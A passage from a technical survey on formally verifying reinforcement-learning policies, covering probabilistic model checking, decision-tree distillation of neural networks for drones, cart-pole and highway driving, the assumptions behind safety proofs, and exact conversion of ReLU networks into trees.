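An MDP, the kind of model that Storm analyses, contains both choices and chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cooperative children's game. In each round, the players throw a die. If it shows a fruit, they pick one of that kind, and if it shows a raven, the raven moves a step closer to the orchard. If it shows a basket, they may pick any fruit, which is the only choice in the game. They win if they collect all the fruit before the raven arrives. Once the players fix a rule for the basket, such as picking from the fullest tree, only chance remains, and they have a definite probability of winning.

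A policy removes the choices from any MDP in the same way. Let $P(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Under the policy $\pi$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P_\pi(s,s') = P(s,\pi(s),s').$$

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with no decisions left to make. If the policy itself chooses at random, taking action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the chain averages over the actions:

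$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example in which a policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from state A to state B with probability 0.2. The resulting Markov chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.06.

### The chance of reaching a bad state

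Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching a bad state within $k$ steps from $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is bad, and 0 if $s$ is safe and $k = 0$. Otherwise,

$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s').$$

A model checker can start with $k = 0$ and work upwards, updating every state once per step. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.001 per step in every safe state. The probability of surviving 100 steps is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$, so the probability of failure is about 9.5 per cent. Over 200 steps it is about 18 per cent.

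Without a time limit, the same unknown probabilities appear on both sides of the equation, which gives one linear equation per state. If each step also has a 0.01 chance of reaching the goal and ending the run, the failure probability $p$ satisfies $p = 0.001 + 0.989p$, so $p = 1/11$, or about 9.1 per cent. Storm solves millions of such equations numerically, to a chosen precision.

This method does not require a tree. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross used to check the transport policies in the previous section, starts from the initial state, evaluates the policy there, adds the possible next states and repeats the process from them. The policy can be a neural network of any size, because the tool only needs its output in one state at a time. However, the model must be finite, and the policy must not have memory.

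Verifying a distilled tree can also miss a risk in the original network if that network chooses its actions at random. Gross and Spieker checked a network that plays a simplified version of the climbing game Crazy Climber. If it always takes its most likely action, the probability of ever being hit by a falling object is 0. If it samples its actions, as it did in training, the probability is 1, because a small chance of a wrong move adds up over an unlimited run. A tree that copies only the most likely action could therefore pass the check even though the sampling network is certain to fail it.

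### Trees for communicating drones

Farooq and Iqbal apply probabilistic model checking to distilled trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Teams of three, five or seven drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. Each drone can see targets up to two cells away and can send one of 128 messages to drones within a distance of 8. The networks are recurrent, and the memory they carry from step to step rules out the direct check with COOL-MC.

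Each drone gets its own tree. Trees that used only the raw observations agreed with the networks in 78.2 per cent of held-out decisions. With up to 50 additional features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, agreement rose to 97.9 per cent for five drones, and was 98.2 per cent for three and 96.8 per cent for seven. A tree for the five-drone team has about 1,800 tests and a depth of 15.

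The model that the checker analyses differs from these trees in two ways. First, each leaf chooses its action only with a certain probability, 0.94 on average, and otherwise a random alternative. This is meant to represent the tree's errors. Second, the checker analyses two drones at a time. For the rest of the team, it uses movement frequencies that Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They then add up the collision probabilities of all pairs:

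$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

This inequality, the union bound, always holds, but it gives a true upper limit only if the probability for each pair is correct. For seven drones, the sum over 21 pairs is 0.41 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal put the error of each estimate at up to 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points in total. With that error, the sum could be as high as 2.09 per cent, about twice their limit of 1 per cent, although they conclude that it would still be well below the limit.

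They checked 18 properties for the five-drone team in 52 minutes, and 16 met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. For six of the 18, they also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
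| Team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The other failed property, about drones taking different roles, reached 68.8 per cent instead of the required 75. A "collision" means two drones occupy the same cell, so drones that swap cells in one step do not count as colliding.

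### What the comparison says about the networks

The simulations are good evidence that the networks rarely collide under the simulated conditions. A rate of 0.2 per cent is about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. But this evidence comes from running the networks, so building a tree does not strengthen it.

The tree would add something if its results could replace simulations that nobody has run, but the comparison only weakly supports this. It leaves out 12 of the 18 properties, including two of the five safety properties (deadlock and loss of contact). On the six properties it covers, every difference is larger than the sampling error, so the tree model and the networks do behave differently. The networks did better on all six, but this may not hold for the other properties or for other starting positions. Farooq and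 Iqbal suggest rechecking the trees with the drones starting in clusters or near the edge, but the results would apply only to the trees, and the networks would need new simulations.

High agreement does not guarantee that a policy meets its requirements either. Bastani and colleagues showed this with a constructed example, and Gross's experiments add real cases. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of states but met its safety requirement with probability 0. Others chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of states but still completed their task with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

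Farooq and Iqbal therefore looked at where the trees and networks disagree. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occur when another drone is within two cells, and they think this is why the safety results match so closely. Whether this explanation holds depends on how common such states are. If they make up less than 7 per cent of all states, the trees disagree with the networks more often there than elsewhere.

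Farooq and Iqbal also state a worst-case bound. The networks' failure probability is at most the trees' failure probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the bound is 4.2, which they acknowledge is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The collision bound would stay below 1 per cent only if the trees disagreed with the networks in no more than about one decision in 29,000.

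Some of the published figures contradict each other. The paper reports that the property of capturing "at least three" targets is satisfied, which requires a probability of at least 70 per cent, but it gives the probability of capturing all targets as 43.8 per cent. There are only three targets and both properties cover 200 steps, so they should have the same probability. The paper also states that the drones start in uniformly random cells. Any given drone would then be out of range of the other four at the start of at least 19 per cent of runs, but the reported probability that the whole team stays connected throughout is 94.3 per cent. The results should be treated as provisional until these contradictions are explained.

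### Bounding the network directly

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a bound that holds for the network itself, even if it chooses its actions at random. Their systems have continuous states, so they group the states into sets and follow these sets over time. The network may give an action different probabilities in different states of the same set. For each action, an optimiser solves two problems to find the highest and lowest scores the network can give that action anywhere in the set. These scores give a range for each action's probability. If a range is too wide, the method splits the set and tries again.

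The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. The model checker uses the worst value in every range, so the failure probability it computes is an upper bound for every start state. Wide ranges make this bound loose. For example, if the chance of failure per step is known only to lie between 1 and 5 per cent, the chance over seven steps lies between 6.8 and 30.2 per cent, and the computed bound is 30.2 per cent.

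Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units on three tasks, with a limit of three hours per run. For a bouncing ball that a paddle has to keep in motion, they proved a failure probability of 0 over 20 steps. For an inverted pendulum, they reached six steps and a bound of 5.7 per cent in about 70 minutes. For a car following another car, they reached seven steps, with bounds ranging from 62 per cent in 29 minutes to 3.1 per cent in 152 minutes, depending on the shape and precision of the sets. Most of the time went into building the sets and ranges rather than solving the interval MDP.

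Using a tree would avoid much of this work. Splitting a set at the tree's thresholds gives pieces that each have a single action, or fixed action probabilities if the leaves store them, so handling the policy requires no ranges or optimisation. Only the usual difficulties of set propagation remain. Bacci and Parker did not test trees, so their results do not show how much time this would save. The bound would also apply only to the tree, not to the network that their bound covers.

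Intervals could also make the drone results more reliable. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that replacing their measured frequencies with 99 per cent confidence intervals would raise the collision bound from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent. The intervals would account for errors in the model of the other drones, but not for the difference between trees and networks.

### Why a small policy does not shrink the team

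With several agents, each state of the model must describe all of them. One drone on the grid has 400 possible positions, two have 160,000, and five have about $10^{13}$, before counting messages, captured targets or time. This growth is called state explosion. Replacing each drone's network with a tree does not reduce these numbers, because they depend on the environment and the number of drones.

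Checking the drones in pairs avoids the $10^{13}$ combinations of positions. But Farooq and Iqbal report only about 160,000 reachable states for a pair, which is no more than the number of position combinations for two drones. Random starts alone would account for all of these states, yet the model is also supposed to track messages, targets and time.

Fixing the agents' policies can make the model smaller, because the resulting chain contains only the states that those policies can reach. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) demonstrates this on a game where agents take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option. The full model had 100,663,296 states for 23 agents, and the checker ran out of memory with 24. When trained networks made the choices, the chain for 100 agents had only 100 states and 100 transitions, so the game followed a single fixed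 loop.

The networks in this game had two layers of 256 units, so the chain was small because of the actions they chose, not because the policies were compact. In a simulated Pokémon battle, where most actions can fail at random, the same approach gave no answer within 24 hours. It worked only for the end of a battle. In one such case, 6,720 states were reachable, compared with over 31 million in the full model. A tree that chose the same actions would produce the same chain, but evaluating the policy in each state would be faster.

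A property about the order of events can add further states, because the model checker has to record how much of the sequence has already happened. Marzari and colleagues note that combining this record with the original model can make the model exponentially larger.

Splitting a team into pairs suits collisions, which always involve two drones, but whether the team stays connected depends on all of them. For cooperation properties, Farooq and Iqbal analyse groups of drones within communication range, but acknowledge that this may miss effects of messages relayed more than twice. The union bound also loosens as the team grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a collision probability of 0.03 per cent, the sum is 1.35 per cent. This exceeds the 1 per cent limit, so the check would fail even if the team's true collision probability were below the limit.

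## What a proof guarantees about the deployed policy

The collision bound for the drone teams holds only if Farooq and Iqbal estimated the behaviour of the other drones correctly. Every proof about a policy that acts over time depends on conditions of this kind. It is a conditional statement: this policy, in this model, from these start states, up to this horizon, has this property. Let $F(s,a)$ be the set of next states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. A safety proof then establishes

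$$\Big(s_0 \in S_0 \ \land\ \forall t < n:\ a_t = \pi(s_t) \,\land\, s_{t+1} \in F(s_t, a_t)\Big) \ \Rightarrow\ \forall t \le n:\ s_t \notin E.$$

Everything to the left of the arrow is a condition the real machine must meet. If the machine breaks one of them, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the machine, which may or may not be safe. The condition $a_t = \pi(s_t)$ requires the software to compute the policy exactly as the proof defines it and to read the state correctly. People choose the unsafe set $E$, and the proof does not rule out harms outside it.

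The table lists the main proofs about single policies, plus a proof about highway driving from *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025).

| Policy | Model | Start set | Horizon | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: toy Pong, repaired 31-node tree | exact, piecewise linear | ball in upper half | unlimited | never misses the ball |
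| Bastani and colleagues: cart-pole, one test | linear | all entries within 0.05 | 10 steps | pole's angle within a limit |
| Bastani and colleagues: cart-pole, linear leaves | degree-5 Taylor | all entries within 0.03 | unlimited | converges, if the state stays in one leaf |
| Schilling and colleagues: cart-pole, two tests | differential equation | includes all entries within 0.05 | unlimited | pole within 0.06 radians |
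| König and colleagues: cart-pole, up to seven tests deep | benchmark's update rule | all entries within 0.05 | at least 92.7 steps on average | pole and cart within limits |
| König and colleagues: mountain car, up to seven tests deep | benchmark's update rule | at rest, $-0.6$ to $-0.4$ | 200 steps | reaches the hilltop |
| Zhu and colleagues: pendulum, three linear rules | polynomial, Euler steps | angle and velocity within 20° | unlimited | stays within 23° |
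| Prebet and colleagues: car, braking rule | differential equation with ranges | enough room to brake | unlimited | no collision with the car ahead |

### How much model error the example tolerates

In the running example, the two-leaf tree maps $[-1, 1]$ into $(-0.5, 0.5]$. Suppose the real system adds a disturbance $d$ at each step, so that $x' = 0.9x + a + d$. If $|d| \le 0.5$ at every step, the state stays in $[-1, 1]$ and the system is safe forever. This margin of 0.5 per step is exact, because any larger disturbance can push the state out of $[-1, 1]$. For example, a disturbance of 0.6 can move the state from 0 to 1.1.

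A disturbance can represent an error in the model as well as a physical effect such as a gust of wind. If the true coefficient is $c$ instead of 0.9, the model is wrong by $(c - 0.9)x$, which is at most $|c - 0.9|$ inside the interval. The margin therefore covers every $c$ from 0.4 to 1.4. The tree is safe for a wider range, from $-0.5$ to $1.5$, because a wrong coefficient causes the largest error at $x = \pm 1$, where the tree tolerates a larger disturbance than it does at $x = 0$. Treating every error as an arbitrary disturbance is sound, but it can reject models in which the policy is safe.

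The margin also depends on the policy. Suppose a tree chooses the action 0 when $x$ is between $-0.4$ and $0.4$, and otherwise chooses the action of size 0.5 that pushes $x$ toward zero. The undisturbed next state then stays between $-0.4$ and $0.4$, so the tree tolerates disturbances of up to 0.6. This is the largest margin possible with the actions $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$, because the best action at $x = 1$ leads to 0.4.

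Robust proofs include such margins by using a worst-case model for $F$, as the shields of Anderson and colleagues do. For a known mathematical approximation, one can calculate how large $F$ has to be. The linear cart-pole model of Bastani and colleagues replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. The error is less than 0.0016 up to 0.2094 radians, the angle at which the standard task counts the pole as fallen, so a model that allows any value within 0.0016 of $\theta$ would include the true sine over that range. The degree-5 polynomial in their stability proof has an error of less than $4 \times 10^{-9}$ at the same angle.

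A proof does not guarantee how the deployed policy will behave if its equations leave out friction, a sloping track or a delay in the motor. Engineers have to measure those effects, and the measurements may no longer be accurate a year later. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems have disturbances and change over time. They leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to one closed loop or to a whole set of environments.

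Some disturbances have no maximum size. If $d$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.125, it exceeds 0.5 in size about once in 16,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, this happens at least once with a probability of about 6 per cent, so a proof for disturbances up to 0.5 guarantees safety over those steps with a probability of at least about 94 per cent.

### Slow reactions and weak brakes

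Prebet and colleagues express their margins as physical quantities. Their model has two cars in one lane. The rear car's controller may choose any acceleration that leaves the car able to stop in time, and otherwise it must brake. The controller may run at irregular intervals of at most $T$ seconds. The rear car's brakes may deliver any deceleration between $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$, and the car ahead may accelerate or brake freely within its own limits.

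If the rear car wants to hold its speed $v_e$ behind a car travelling at $v_o$, the rule requires

$$\text{gap} \;>\; L + v_e T + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

where $L$ is the length of a car. The car may travel $v_e T$ before its next decision. The last two terms are its stopping distance with the weakest brakes and the other car's with the strongest. For example, let both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with $L = 5$ metres, $T = 1$ second and decelerations between 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then exceed $5 + 30 + 90 - 56.25 = 68.75$ metres. With instant reactions and equal brakes, just over 5 metres would be enough, so nearly all of the distance is margin.

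Prebet and colleagues proved with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, that this rule prevents collisions for unlimited time. They then found that cars in highway-env, the driving simulator that came with the case study, behaved differently from the car in the theorem. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" only lowers a target speed by 5, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 responds to "brake" by speeding up to 15. The theorem does not cover such a car, so they switched the simulator to direct control of the acceleration and trained a new neural network.

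This network drove without trouble in the usual simulation, where other drivers rarely brake hard and the car always has its full braking power. But a verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network broke the safety rule. When the car ahead made emergency stops and the controlled car's brakes worked at their weakest, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor derived from the proof, which replaced unsafe actions with braking, it had no crashes in 1,000 such runs.

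### Crashes that depend on the time step

A second network, trained with more emergency stops, also failed verification. In 221 of the simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked immediately, which the theorem rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced the contradiction to the simulator, which uses Euler's method with coarse time steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

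If the simulator moves a car for the whole of each step at the speed it had when the step began, it overestimates braking distance. A car braking from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, but the simulated distance is 91.5 metres with ten steps per second and 90.15 metres with a hundred. The error is smaller for a slower car ahead, so the simulated gap between the two cars shrinks more than the real one would.

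Here the proof was more accurate than the test, but the test can be more accurate when the proof itself uses the coarse steps. König and colleagues take the benchmark's update rule as the dynamics, so their result covers the simulated cart at each update but not the motion of a physical cart between updates. Prebet and colleagues concede that when the model and simulator conflict, the conflict alone is not enough to determine which one is wrong. They trusted the model because the case study had a written specification, which many projects lack.

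### A verified quadrotor that crashed

Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran verified controllers outside simulation in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*. Their policies are neural networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each, small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller. The verification is statistical, which makes it weaker than a proof. It establishes with 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of scenarios drawn from a given distribution violate the safety limits or fall below a performance bound.

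If a policy completes 459 random scenarios without a failure, we can claim with 99 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios, because a policy with a higher failure rate would pass this test with a probability below $0.99^{459} \approx 0.0099$. The cart-pole tree that failed from only 12 of $10^8$ starts would almost certainly pass, and a tree that failed a thousand times as often would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

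The experiment compared a network that controlled the quadrotor's four rotors alone with one that added corrections to a linear controller calculated from an approximate model. Each design was tested in five sizes, at 50 and at 100 decisions per second. All ten policies with a linear controller passed verification, compared with seven of the ten networks that worked alone. The team then flew the best verified policy of each design, at each rate, through a series of waypoints in an indoor cage. The network working alone completed the course, but the policy with the linear controller crashed at both rates.

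Cao, Curcio and colleagues blame the approximate model behind the linear controller. Their explanation fits the results from a more detailed simulator, which used the manufacturer's model of the aircraft and in which the design that crashed did better than the other. This evidence comes from only one aircraft and a handful of flights.

The verification's margin protects only against the kinds of random error included in the simulation. The simulated sensors multiplied each reading by a random factor close to 1, and the simulated motors added random noise with an average of zero. The margin does not cover a wrong thrust estimate, which pushes the aircraft in the same direction at every step, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many steps. It also does not cover a sensor mounted at a slight tilt. Such a sensor can give a nonzero reading when the true value is zero, and multiplying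 zero by a random factor cannot reproduce that error.

### From the sensor to the state

A policy acts on the reading, not on the state. Suppose that the sensor in the running example may be wrong by up to $\eta$. The tree then sometimes picks the wrong leaf, but only if the true state is within $\eta$ of the threshold at 0. In the worst case, the state is $\eta$, the tree reads 0 and pushes the wrong way, and the next state is $0.9\eta + 0.5$. With a disturbance of up to $\delta$ as well, the system stays safe as long as

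$$0.9\,\eta + \delta \le 0.5.$$

A sensor error of 0.2 uses up 0.18 of the margin and leaves 0.32 for disturbances.

This calculation needs a limit on the sensor's error, which the data sheet may give for a position encoder. But a camera's readings come from a program that finds objects in images, and that program's errors can be of any size. The Atari Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues has this problem, because a separate program extracts its inputs from the screen and the robustness check covers only the tree. If that program mistakes another bright object for the ball, even a correct tree will be acting on the wrong ball position.

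Small extraction errors matter too, because the tree's inputs include the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). If the extractor computes these by comparing successive frames, an error of up to 1 in each position can become an error of 2 in the velocity, 4 in the acceleration and 8 in the jerk. The largest robustness radius measured at the five tested states was 2.8, which is too small to guarantee the same action at any of them after position errors of 1.

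Bastani and colleagues consider a symbolic state reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most verification tasks need a symbolic model of the dynamics anyway. That is a good reason to verify the tree on symbolic states. But a guarantee for the whole system would also need a bound on the extractor's error over every image the camera might produce, and it is hard even to define that set of images.

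### Starts outside the set and harms outside the specification

Cart-pole proofs usually let the pole start up to 0.05 radians from upright, so they may not cover a run that starts at 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees). They may also not cover what happens after someone shoves the pole mid-run, because the shove in effect restarts the run from a new state. A monitor can check whether that state is still inside an inductive invariant, but a ten-step proof doesn't provide one.

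In the highway example with two cars at 30 metres per second, the car behind needs a gap of more than 38.75 metres even if it brakes at once. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead of it, the system enters a state that the theorem excludes. No run of the model reaches that state, because the model has no lane changes.

The specification can also omit a harm the designer would have wanted to exclude. For example, the cart-pole proofs that limit only the pole's angle still allow the cart to hit the end of its track. The highway theorem covers one other car at a time, and the emergency action is to brake if that car is in front and accelerate if it is behind. A driver with cars both in front and behind cannot do both, and a collision from behind does not violate the property about the car in front.

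### Arithmetic and the stored policy

Proofs usually treat the policy as a function of exact real numbers, while the deployed program works with rounded ones. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that correct bounds on a neural network's exact output may not contain the deployed program's output. An axis-aligned tree is less vulnerable to rounding because its tests only compare inputs with stored thresholds, but those thresholds can change. Rounding the thresholds of the two-test cart-pole tree to two decimals to save memory, for example, turns $\theta \le -0.014$ into $\theta \le -0.01$. At $\theta = -0.012$ and $\omega = 0$, the original tree pushes with $+1$ and the rounded tree with $-1$. The rounded tree is a different policy and needs its own proof. Cao, Curcio and colleagues make the same point about networks compressed after verification.

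A policy proved safe with a margin can remain safe under such changes. In the running example, a small shift of the threshold is harmless because both actions are safe near 0. A proof with no margin at the threshold does not guarantee safety after such a shift.

Rounding affects the verifier as well. König and colleagues verified twelve cart-pole trees twice, once with redundant branches and once without. Removing these branches does not change any action, but it lowered the average number of proven steps from 64.1 to 63.5. They attribute the difference to rounding near the thresholds, which depends on how the tree is laid out. Both results are still valid lower bounds.

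## What a proof says about the original network

A proof about a distilled tree does not cover the original network without further conditions. Even rounding a threshold in a verified tree produces a different policy that needs its own proof, and the network usually differs from the tree much more than that. A proof that covered the network would still be useful, because the network often earns more reward and developers may want to run it. Marzari and colleagues call the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to deployment.

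### A network that agrees on 99.95 per cent of decisions

In the running example, suppose a network chooses the same action as the two-leaf tree except when $x$ is above 0.9, where it plays $+0.5$ instead of $-0.5$. The tree keeps every run that starts in $[-1, 1]$ inside that interval forever. From 0.95, however, the network moves the state to $0.855 + 0.5 = 1.355$, which is unsafe. It then keeps playing $+0.5$, and the state approaches 5.

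Suppose we run the tree for 100 steps from start states drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$ and compare each of its decisions with the network's. The two disagree only when the state is above 0.9. This happens in 5 per cent of runs, and only at the start, because the tree keeps the state between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ after the first step. The tree and network therefore disagree once every 20 runs on average, and agree on 99.95 per cent of decisions. Yet the network leaves the safe set from 5 per cent of the starts.

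The agreement rate also depends on which policy produces the runs. If the network produces them, a run that starts above 0.9 has 100 disagreements in a row, and agreement drops to 95 per cent. If every run starts between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, agreement is 100 per cent whichever policy produces the runs, even though the network still fails when it starts from 0.95.

A trained network can be unsafe even if a verified program would rarely need to override it. Zhu and colleagues tightened the safety limits of their pendulum to $30°$ and synthesised a program that they proved safe. Without the program, the network entered the unsafe region in 41 of 1,000 runs. It never did so when the program was used as a shield, which overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions, or about one in 12,000.

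### What an average can support

Average agreement limits how often the network fails, because the tree and the network produce the same run until they first disagree. Since the tree in the example never fails, Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound limits the network's failure probability over 100 steps to $100 \times 0.0005$, or 5 per cent, which is also the exact value here. But the bound holds only for starts drawn from the same distribution and does not identify any particular start as safe, whereas a safety proof covers every start.

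Agreement measured on a sample is weaker still. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* measures it on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. If a network misbehaves in a region that contains one in 100,000 of the states it visits, a random sample of 20,000 states has an 82 per cent chance of missing that region.

Equal reward has the same limits. In toy Pong, the network and the tree of Bastani and colleagues both earned the maximum of 250 points, yet there was a starting state from which the tree lost. They tested the network on 50 games, and 50 perfect games rule out only failure rates above 5.8 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). The faulty network in the running example would pass 50 test runs about 8 per cent of the time. If the reward measures something other than safety, such as speed, two policies can earn the same reward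 even though only one is safe.

Bastani and colleagues also prove a theorem about expected reward. Let $J$ be the expected cost of a policy, meaning its expected total reward with a minus sign. For the tree $\hat\pi$ and the network $\pi^*$, the theorem states that, with high probability,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_N$ is the training loss after $N$ rounds, and the last term is constant up to logarithmic factors. The bound limits how much worse the tree can be than the network. Someone who has verified the tree needs a limit in the other direction, and the theorem gives none.

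The running example shows the difference. If a policy earns 1 for each safe state out of 100, the tree always earns 100. The network earns 100 from 95 per cent of starts and 1 from the rest, where only the start state is safe, so it averages 95.05. The bound holds comfortably because the tree earns more than the network. The theorem does not strictly apply to VIPER, but to a related algorithm, Q-DAGGER, which requires a convex loss. Decision trees do not have one, so Bastani and colleagues describe their tree-fitting step as a heuristic.

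VIPER's weighting can even keep the network's worst mistakes out of the tree. A state's weight is the loss from choosing the worst action instead of the network's action, so it is zero if the network already chooses the worst action. At $x = 0.95$, the network's action and the worst action both earn 1, so VIPER gives the state no weight. Training then doesn't penalize the tree for failing to copy the mistake, which improves the tree's policy but makes it represent the network less accurately.

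Zhu and colleagues' search has a similar effect because it penalises programs that reach unsafe states. They report that for their 18-variable oscillator, whose network made many unsafe decisions, the penalty made the search favour safety over similarity to the network. Any procedure that keeps only surrogates proved safe will also tend to select those that differ from an unsafe network in the decisions that make it unsafe.

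### Converting the network exactly

If the tree and the network choose the same action in every state, they produce the same closed loop, and every proof about one holds for the other. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network and notes that the challenge is to find and store all of its regions.

The faulty network in the example needs only one ReLU unit. Let its score be

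$$g(x) = 9\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.8) - x,$$

and let it play $+0.5$ if $g(x) \ge 0$ and $-0.5$ otherwise. (This rule also gives $+0.5$ at 0.9 itself, a difference that does not affect the percentages.) The unit is off up to 0.8, where the score is $-x$. Above 0.8 it is on, and the score is $8x - 7.2$. Splitting first on the unit and then on the sign of the score gives four leaves:

| States | Unit | Score | Action |
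|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ | off | $-x$ | $+0.5$ |
| $0 < x \le 0.8$ | off | $-x$ | $-0.5$ |
| $0.8 < x < 0.9$ | on | $8x - 7.2$ | $-0.5$ |
| $x \ge 0.9$ | on | $8x - 7.2$ | $+0.5$ |

The last leaf maps its part of $[-1, 1]$ to states between 1.31 and 1.4, so a verifier finds the failure immediately, but the distilled tree has no such leaf.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, automate this for networks that select the action with the highest score. Their algorithm starts with a root node that contains all states and applies three rules:

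1. If some ReLU unit can be either on or off among the states at a node, split the node where that unit switches.
2. If no unit can still switch but two actions can each have the highest score, split where their scores are equal.
3. Otherwise, make the node a leaf with the one action that remains.

A linear program checks whether each side of a split contains any states, and the algorithm builds only the sides that do. Chang and colleagues call the tree a "soft decision tree" because every node passes a weighted sum of the state's entries through a smooth function, the sigmoid. The node then compares the output with 0.5, which is the same as comparing the sum with zero, so the tree works like an ordinary oblique tree and each state follows one path.

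### How large an exact tree becomes

A tree that splits on every unit doubles in size with each one. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, give an exact conversion of this kind and acknowledge that its size grows exponentially with the network. Leaving out empty branches helps a great deal when there are few state variables. For $n$ state variables, $m$ actions and hidden layers of $w_1, w_2, \dots$ units, Chang and colleagues show that the number of leaves is at most

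$$2^{m-1} \prod_{l} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{w_l}{k}.$$

Their largest mountain-car network has two state variables, three actions and two hidden layers of 32 units each. The bound is about 1.1 million leaves, far fewer than the $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible on/off patterns of its 64 hidden units.

They describe this growth as polynomial. It is polynomial in the width of the layers, but the exponent rises with the number of state variables and layers. Zhu and colleagues used hidden layers of 240 and 200 units for their pendulum and oscillator. For ReLU networks of that size, the product in the formula is about $5.8 \times 10^8$ with the pendulum's two variables and about $10^{52}$ with the oscillator's 18. These are upper limits, so a particular network may have far fewer regions, but some networks do need enormous trees. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola,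 2019) shows that $M$ units can represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves, or about a billion for 30 units.

Chang and colleagues converted each of their networks in less than a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole over 25 steps. These results come from unrolling one or two steps at a time and enclosing the reachable states in a box.

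Unrolling all the steps in one formula was much harder. For a mountain-car network with a single hidden unit, whose tree has three leaves, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) beyond 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree. For cart-pole, it exceeded that time beyond ten steps with every controller. Chang and colleagues used their own solver and left more extensive comparisons with leading verification tools to future work, so the speed-ups may not hold for a specialised network verifier.

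They suggest verifying the tree and running the network. In their tests, the tree took longer to compute a decision as the number of layers in the network grew. Verifying the tree and running the network is valid in exact arithmetic. In practice, the tree multiplies the weights together in advance while the network computes layer by layer, so rounding can make them produce different actions near a threshold. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) also converts ReLU networks into equivalent oblique trees, but uses the trees as programmatic policies. If the tree is the policy that runs, a proof about it does not depend on the network.

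*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) converts larger networks by building only the branches that training examples reach. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes, compared with about $6 \times 10^{49}$ years for the method of Nguyen and colleagues. They developed their method to explain networks, but a safety proof also needs the branches that no training example reaches. If the training data in the running example all lay between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the conversion would leave out the faulty leaf. Monke and colleagues note that missing branches can be added later. A verifier could add them whenever the reachable set enters a region that the tree does not yet cover.

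### When the actions are close enough

A proof can also transfer if the network and the tree differ slightly, provided that the tree's proof leaves a margin. Write $\pi_N$ for the network and $\pi_T$ for the tree. Under the network, the running example becomes

$$x' = 0.9x + \pi_T(x) + d, \qquad d = \pi_N(x) - \pi_T(x).$$

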